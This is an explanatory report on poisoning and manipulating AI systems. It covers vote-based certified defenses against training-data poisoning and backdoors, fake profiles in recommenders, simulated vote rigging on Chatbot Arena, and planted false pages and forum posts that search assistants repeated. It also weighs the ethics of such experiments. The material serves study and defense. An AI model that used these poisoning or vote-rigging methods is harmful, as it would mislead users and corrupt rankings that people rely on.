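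Suppose 100 models vote on an email, and 70 choose "spam" and 30 "harmless". In the worst case, every inserted example turns a vote for "spam" into a vote for "harmless", which reduces the lead of 40 by two. After 19 insertions the vote is 51 to 49, and after 20 it is 50 to 50. In general, the number of insertions or deletions that cannot change the answer is

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2, rounded down,

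where t is 1 if ties go to the runner-up and 0 if they go to the winner. For this email, the guarantee covers 20 insertions if ties count as "spam" and 19 if they count as "harmless". Replacing an example counts as one deletion and one insertion and can affect two models, so the guarantee covers only half as many replacements.

The calculation assumes that one bad example can completely control a model, so it holds for any attack. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, because the defender can count the votes on an input that contains the trigger. The guarantee is only that the poison didn't change the answer, so voting doesn't help if the trigger would also have misled models trained on clean data.

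The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10. Even a unanimous vote of k models withstands at most k/2 insertions, so a guarantee against 500 requires at least 1,000 models. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, each model then learns from about 60, which can be enough for handwritten digits but is far too few for photographs.

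The guarantee is stronger if attackers can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the images without their labels, plus the labels in its own part of the training data. With this version, at least half of the CIFAR-10 test images were safe against more than 300 flipped labels.

Language models are harder to protect because they write one token at a time, and a change to one token affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker trained models on separate parts of a preference dataset and had them vote on every token. With 20 models, the basic method could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer, on average, against one changed example, and less than one token against nine.

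It is easier to guarantee that an attacker can't produce one particular harmful output. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 examples of agents using software tools among 500 small models. In the median case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent choose a different tool. Voting together, the models picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Voting also kept the success rate of the preference attack described earlier below 6% in every case, much lower than the guarantees alone would suggest.

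On a single graphics processor, an answer from the 500 models took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but require far more hardware. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining, like the one Hu and colleagues planted, could be in all of them, and they might all vote for the attacker's answer. Extending the guarantee to pretraining would mean training hundreds of language models from scratch, each on a small fraction of the text, which would be very expensive and probably produce much weaker models.

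## Fake votes, profiles and web pages used to sway deployed systems

Some deployed systems continually take in new material from the public. A shop's recommender updates its suggestions as customers rate products, a public leaderboard updates its ranking as visitors vote, and a search assistant looks up web pages when someone asks a question. Anyone who can open an account or publish a page can influence these systems without access to a training set, sometimes within hours. To poison a language model, by contrast, an attacker has to get text past the filters and into its training data, then wait for the next model.

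### Invented profiles in recommenders

The simplest target is an average rating. If an item has 100 ratings averaging 3.0 and someone adds ten fives, the new average is (300 + 50)/110, or about 3.2. If the item had started with only ten ratings, the same ten fives would raise its average to 4.0.

Most recommenders predict a separate rating for each customer. A classic method, user-based collaborative filtering, finds other users with similar past ratings (the customer's neighbours) and predicts

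p = m + Σ sᵥ(rᵥ − mᵥ) / Σ |sᵥ|,

where m is the customer's own average rating, rᵥ is neighbour v's rating of the item, mᵥ is that neighbour's average, and sᵥ measures how similar the two users are. Suppose a customer's average is 3 and there are 20 equally similar neighbours. Fifteen are real and rated the item at their own average, while five are invented and rated it two stars above theirs. The prediction rises from 3.0 to 3.5. Here five invented profiles do more than ten fives did to the average of 100 ratings, because only the 20 neighbours count.

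Researchers usually measure this effect offline by adding invented profiles to a real set of ratings and calculating the prediction shift, the average change in the targeted item's predicted rating. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, did this with film ratings and found that methods comparing users were easier to shift than methods comparing items. A prediction shift doesn't show whether customers would notice, so researchers also count how often the targeted item enters people's top recommendations.

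Offline tests leave out the reactions of real users. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured these reactions in *Social Influence Bias*, an experiment with 101,281 comments posted to a news site where readers could vote on them. They gave randomly chosen comments one fake vote as soon as they appeared. A fake positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote positively and raised the final score by 25% on average. Other readers cancelled out the fake negative votes. Calculating only how far a fake positive vote shifts an average can therefore understate its effect, since genuine positive votes may follow.

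One way to detect invented profiles is to look for ratings that differ unusually from other users' ratings. Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir (2005), in *Preventing Shilling Attacks in Online Recommender Systems*, took the difference between each of a user's ratings and the item's average, divided it by the item's number of ratings, and averaged the results. A rating of 5 for an item that averages 3 adds 0.2 to the user's total before averaging if the item has ten ratings, but only 0.002 if it has a thousand. Other detectors look for groups of profiles that resemble one another more than real customers' profiles do.

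Real customers with unusual tastes can look like fakes too. If 100 of 10,000 profiles are fake, a detector that catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 2% of the real profiles will flag 95 fakes and 198 real customers. The 2% figure may be unreliable, because the ratings treated as real in a test may include fakes that nobody has noticed.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a request, gets answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site then calculates the scores that best fit all the votes, assuming that model A beats model B with probability

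P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are their scores. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of three points means winning 50.4%.

Such small leads make rankings fragile. If a hypothetical model had won half of its 10,000 contests against equally strong opponents, about 87 extra wins would raise its win rate to 50.4%, enough to overtake a model rated three points higher.

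Two studies from January 2025 simulated such manipulation offline. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes. Votes on other models can change a model's rank because the scores are calculated together. This matters because the site has more than 190 models, and only about 1% of new contests involve any particular one. In the simulation, hundreds of rigged votes were enough to improve a model's rank. The researchers tested several defences and concluded that more work was needed.

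In the other study, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated that changing the ranking would take roughly a thousand votes. They found that keeping the models anonymous offered little protection, since a program could identify which model had written an answer more than 95% of the time. They worked with the site's operators, who already had bot protection, limits on the rate of voting and checks for malicious users. The operators were also adding logins and another test to screen out bots. The researchers judged that these measures made an attack much more expensive. Neither simulation is evidence that anyone had rigged the real ranking.

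A company can also gain an advantage without fake votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Some of the top version's lead is luck. If ten versions are equally good and their scores have a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

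The operators disputed several findings. They said that any developer could submit models for testing, and that the site published scores only for models the public could use, so a company couldn't simply report its best test result. They rejected a proposal to publish the scores of private versions but were open to changing how the site selects models for contests.

New votes after release should gradually correct a lucky score, but they don't correct for choosing a version because it suits the site's voters. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, ranked second. The version Meta had released entered the ranking later, at about 32nd. The site's operators said Meta had not interpreted their policy as they expected. They published more than 2,000 of the contests for inspection and revised the policy.

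### False pages repeated by search assistants

Search assistants usually cite the web pages they draw on, but those pages may be false. The risk is greatest in what researchers call a data void, a subject about which the web contains little or nothing reliable, because a false page may be the only source.

In February 2026 the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website that named Germain the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), Google's Gemini and AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, while Anthropic's Claude did not. When Gizmodo later asked Google the same question, Google answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. This doesn't prove that Google's filters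 had improved, because by then there were news reports about the hoax online.

Two research groups ran larger tests. In one, *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles on public platforms about an invented concept, an invented product and a real matter of opinion, then questioned ten search assistants every day. The articles contained made-up phrases and figures that served as canaries. If one appeared in an answer, it had almost certainly come from the articles.

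Eight of the ten assistants cited the articles about the invented concept within a week. Once an assistant had started citing them, it did so in an average of 62.9% of its answers on that subject. This figure excludes assistants that never cited the articles and the days before the others started citing them. Over the whole week and all three subjects, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited an article and 7.5% contained one of the made-up details. Only three assistants cited the articles on the matter of opinion, which people had already discussed widely online. In a second round with ten more invented subjects, 32.4% of 2,100 answers cited the planted posts.

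In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published one false page on each of 56 subjects and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each subject in three tones. Of the 504 answers, 31% used the false page's content or listed the page as a source. The 15 pages that search engines were least likely to find never appeared in the answers, and without them the rate was 42.3%. Features of the writing that are supposed to attract AI systems made no detectable difference.

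| Tone of the question | Answers that used or listed the false page | Share with a warning, where the content was used |
|---|---|---|
| Excited | 33.9% | 25.5% |
| Neutral | 31.0% | 16.0% |
| Sceptical | 28.0% | 40.9% |

Asking sceptically made a warning more likely, but the differences in the first column could be due to chance. The choice of assistant made no clear difference either. Of the 504 answers, 109 (22%) repeated the planted content without a warning. The questions already contained the invented terms, as if someone had told the user to look them up, so these rates don't apply to ordinary searches.

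In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) examined the publishers that assistants cite when answering political questions. They found that exposure to manipulation differed between assistants, but users' profiles had little effect on it.

False claims can also be added to existing pages that the public can write on, such as forum threads. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) studied this method. According to 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, as few as 13 words were often enough to make research assistants pass on spam or scams.

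Similar things happen outside experiments. Before publishing an investigation into a Texas businessman in 2026, ProPublica checked the website of another company registered in his name. The site described an oil-storage firm with more than 850 employees and six international hubs. The company was legally registered, but everything on the site appeared to be fictional. The executives were untraceable, the phone numbers were dead, and the site's code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder. Google's AI Overview still described the business as real and listed it among the notable winners of an industry award. ProPublica could not find out who had made the site or why.

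Some of the manipulation is commercial. In 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, moderators of a biohacking forum complain that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were posting covert advertising for chatbots to pick up. Liu and colleagues found 13 companies that offered to increase clients' visibility in AI answers, and paid a seller of such services $14 to promote an invented research method. The seller published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and an hour later the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one and repeated its made-up details. A single purchase doesn't show how often such services work.

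### What the companies changed

On 15 May 2026 Google updated its spam policy to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" in its definition of spam. Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results. PPC Land (2026) points out that the update added no new rules for website owners and only made explicit that the existing ones cover AI answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Is Aware Of And Warns Against Self-Serving Listicles* (2026) reports that Google had already said in April that it protected Search and Gemini against common forms of manipulation and knew about companies that publish "best of" lists to promote themselves.

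There is little evidence on how well this works. Liu and colleagues ran their main experiment in April, before the update. Myle writes in *Google's AI is Being Manipulated While Company Scrambles* that AI Overviews now remove obvious self-promotion and more often mark medical and financial advice as uncertain, but gives no measurements. The fictional oil company was exposed after the update. Google told ProPublica that good information may not exist for such uncommon searches and that it uses these examples to improve its systems. The web host suspended the site after ProPublica contacted it.

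DuckDuckGo's false summary about Donald Trump's death also appears to have been corrected, but Reddit took no action against the group behind the posts. A spokesperson told AdNews that the group was clearly satire, so it was not misleading under Reddit's policy. A person would recognise the joke, since one post gave the vice president's age as 205, but the search assistant treated the claim as fact. Reddit says its improved detection of coordinated fake activity, which relies partly on language models, now blocks 23 million views of spam a day.

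Publishing a correction fills a gap in the available information but doesn't always stop chatbots from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several chatbots repeated false claims both before and after it had debunked them.

Liu and colleagues suggest that assistants draw on a wider range of sources, give less weight to new posts on sites where anyone can publish, and check for near-identical posts that appear at the same time. They have not tested any of these measures. Guerra and colleagues want assistants to say when an answer rests on thin evidence. Both approaches could also suppress accurate information, because accurate information about a small club or a newly discovered species may also come from only one web page.

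### The ethics of planting falsehoods in public

Unlike a laboratory test, a public test can measure whether a real search engine will find the false page and an assistant will use it. But people who haven't agreed to take part may believe the falsehood, and the testers can't be sure of removing it.

The usual precaution is to choose a harmless subject. Liu and colleagues excluded health, finance, politics and public safety, and Germain got permission from the real journalists named in the hot-dog article. Guerra and colleagues used fictional people and organisations and avoided medical advice. They write that they tied their invented news only to harmless events such as trade fairs, but their list includes a made-up claim linked to coverage of the Jeffrey Epstein case. This is only one of the 56 subjects, but it shows why someone other than the experimenters should review the list.

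Medical falsehoods are riskier. Researchers at the University of Gothenburg invented an eye disease called bixonimania and put fake papers about it online. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) records that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot presented the disease as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that systems and their users can fall for even obviously false information. *‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake papers as genuine in the medical journal *Cureus*, which later retracted their article. Obvious jokes in a fake paper are therefore not a sufficient safeguard, because a citation or summary can leave them out.

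Clean-up has limits too. Guerra and colleagues took all their pages offline after the experiment. Liu and colleagues deleted the posts they controlled within four weeks of each phase, labelled as research any they could still edit, watched for copies and questioned the assistants again. But Doubao was still citing deleted articles four days after their removal, when the daily measurements ended. The team could only ask for the removal of the 13 posts they had paid for, because these were on other people's accounts. Buying the posts showed that the trade exists, but it also gave the seller money.

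Testers also have to decide whom to tell and how much to publish. Liu and colleagues reported their findings to all ten companies, and six acknowledged them. The researchers withheld their article templates because these could help manipulators. Guerra and colleagues released their code and the false pages, which makes their results easier to check but also to misuse. They separately warned OpenAI that ChatGPT's interface revealed details of its internal searches.

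People who poison search results as a protest usually offer no such safeguards. *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026) discusses the argument that this is civil disobedience, and mentions an invented Cantonese-speaking cat in a top hat that Google's AI Overviews described as real. Wilkowski doubts that such stunts amount to resistance against the exploitation of creative work. The stunts also mostly mislead users, who had no say in how the company collected its data.

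Testers can answer some questions without publishing falsehoods. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) describes a contained experiment in which AI research agents worked with fabricated datasets. In 49.6% of runs, the agent's final report included the false findings without detecting the fabrication or adding a caveat. Such a test can show how agents handle fabricated data they are given, but not how often they would find it on the open web.
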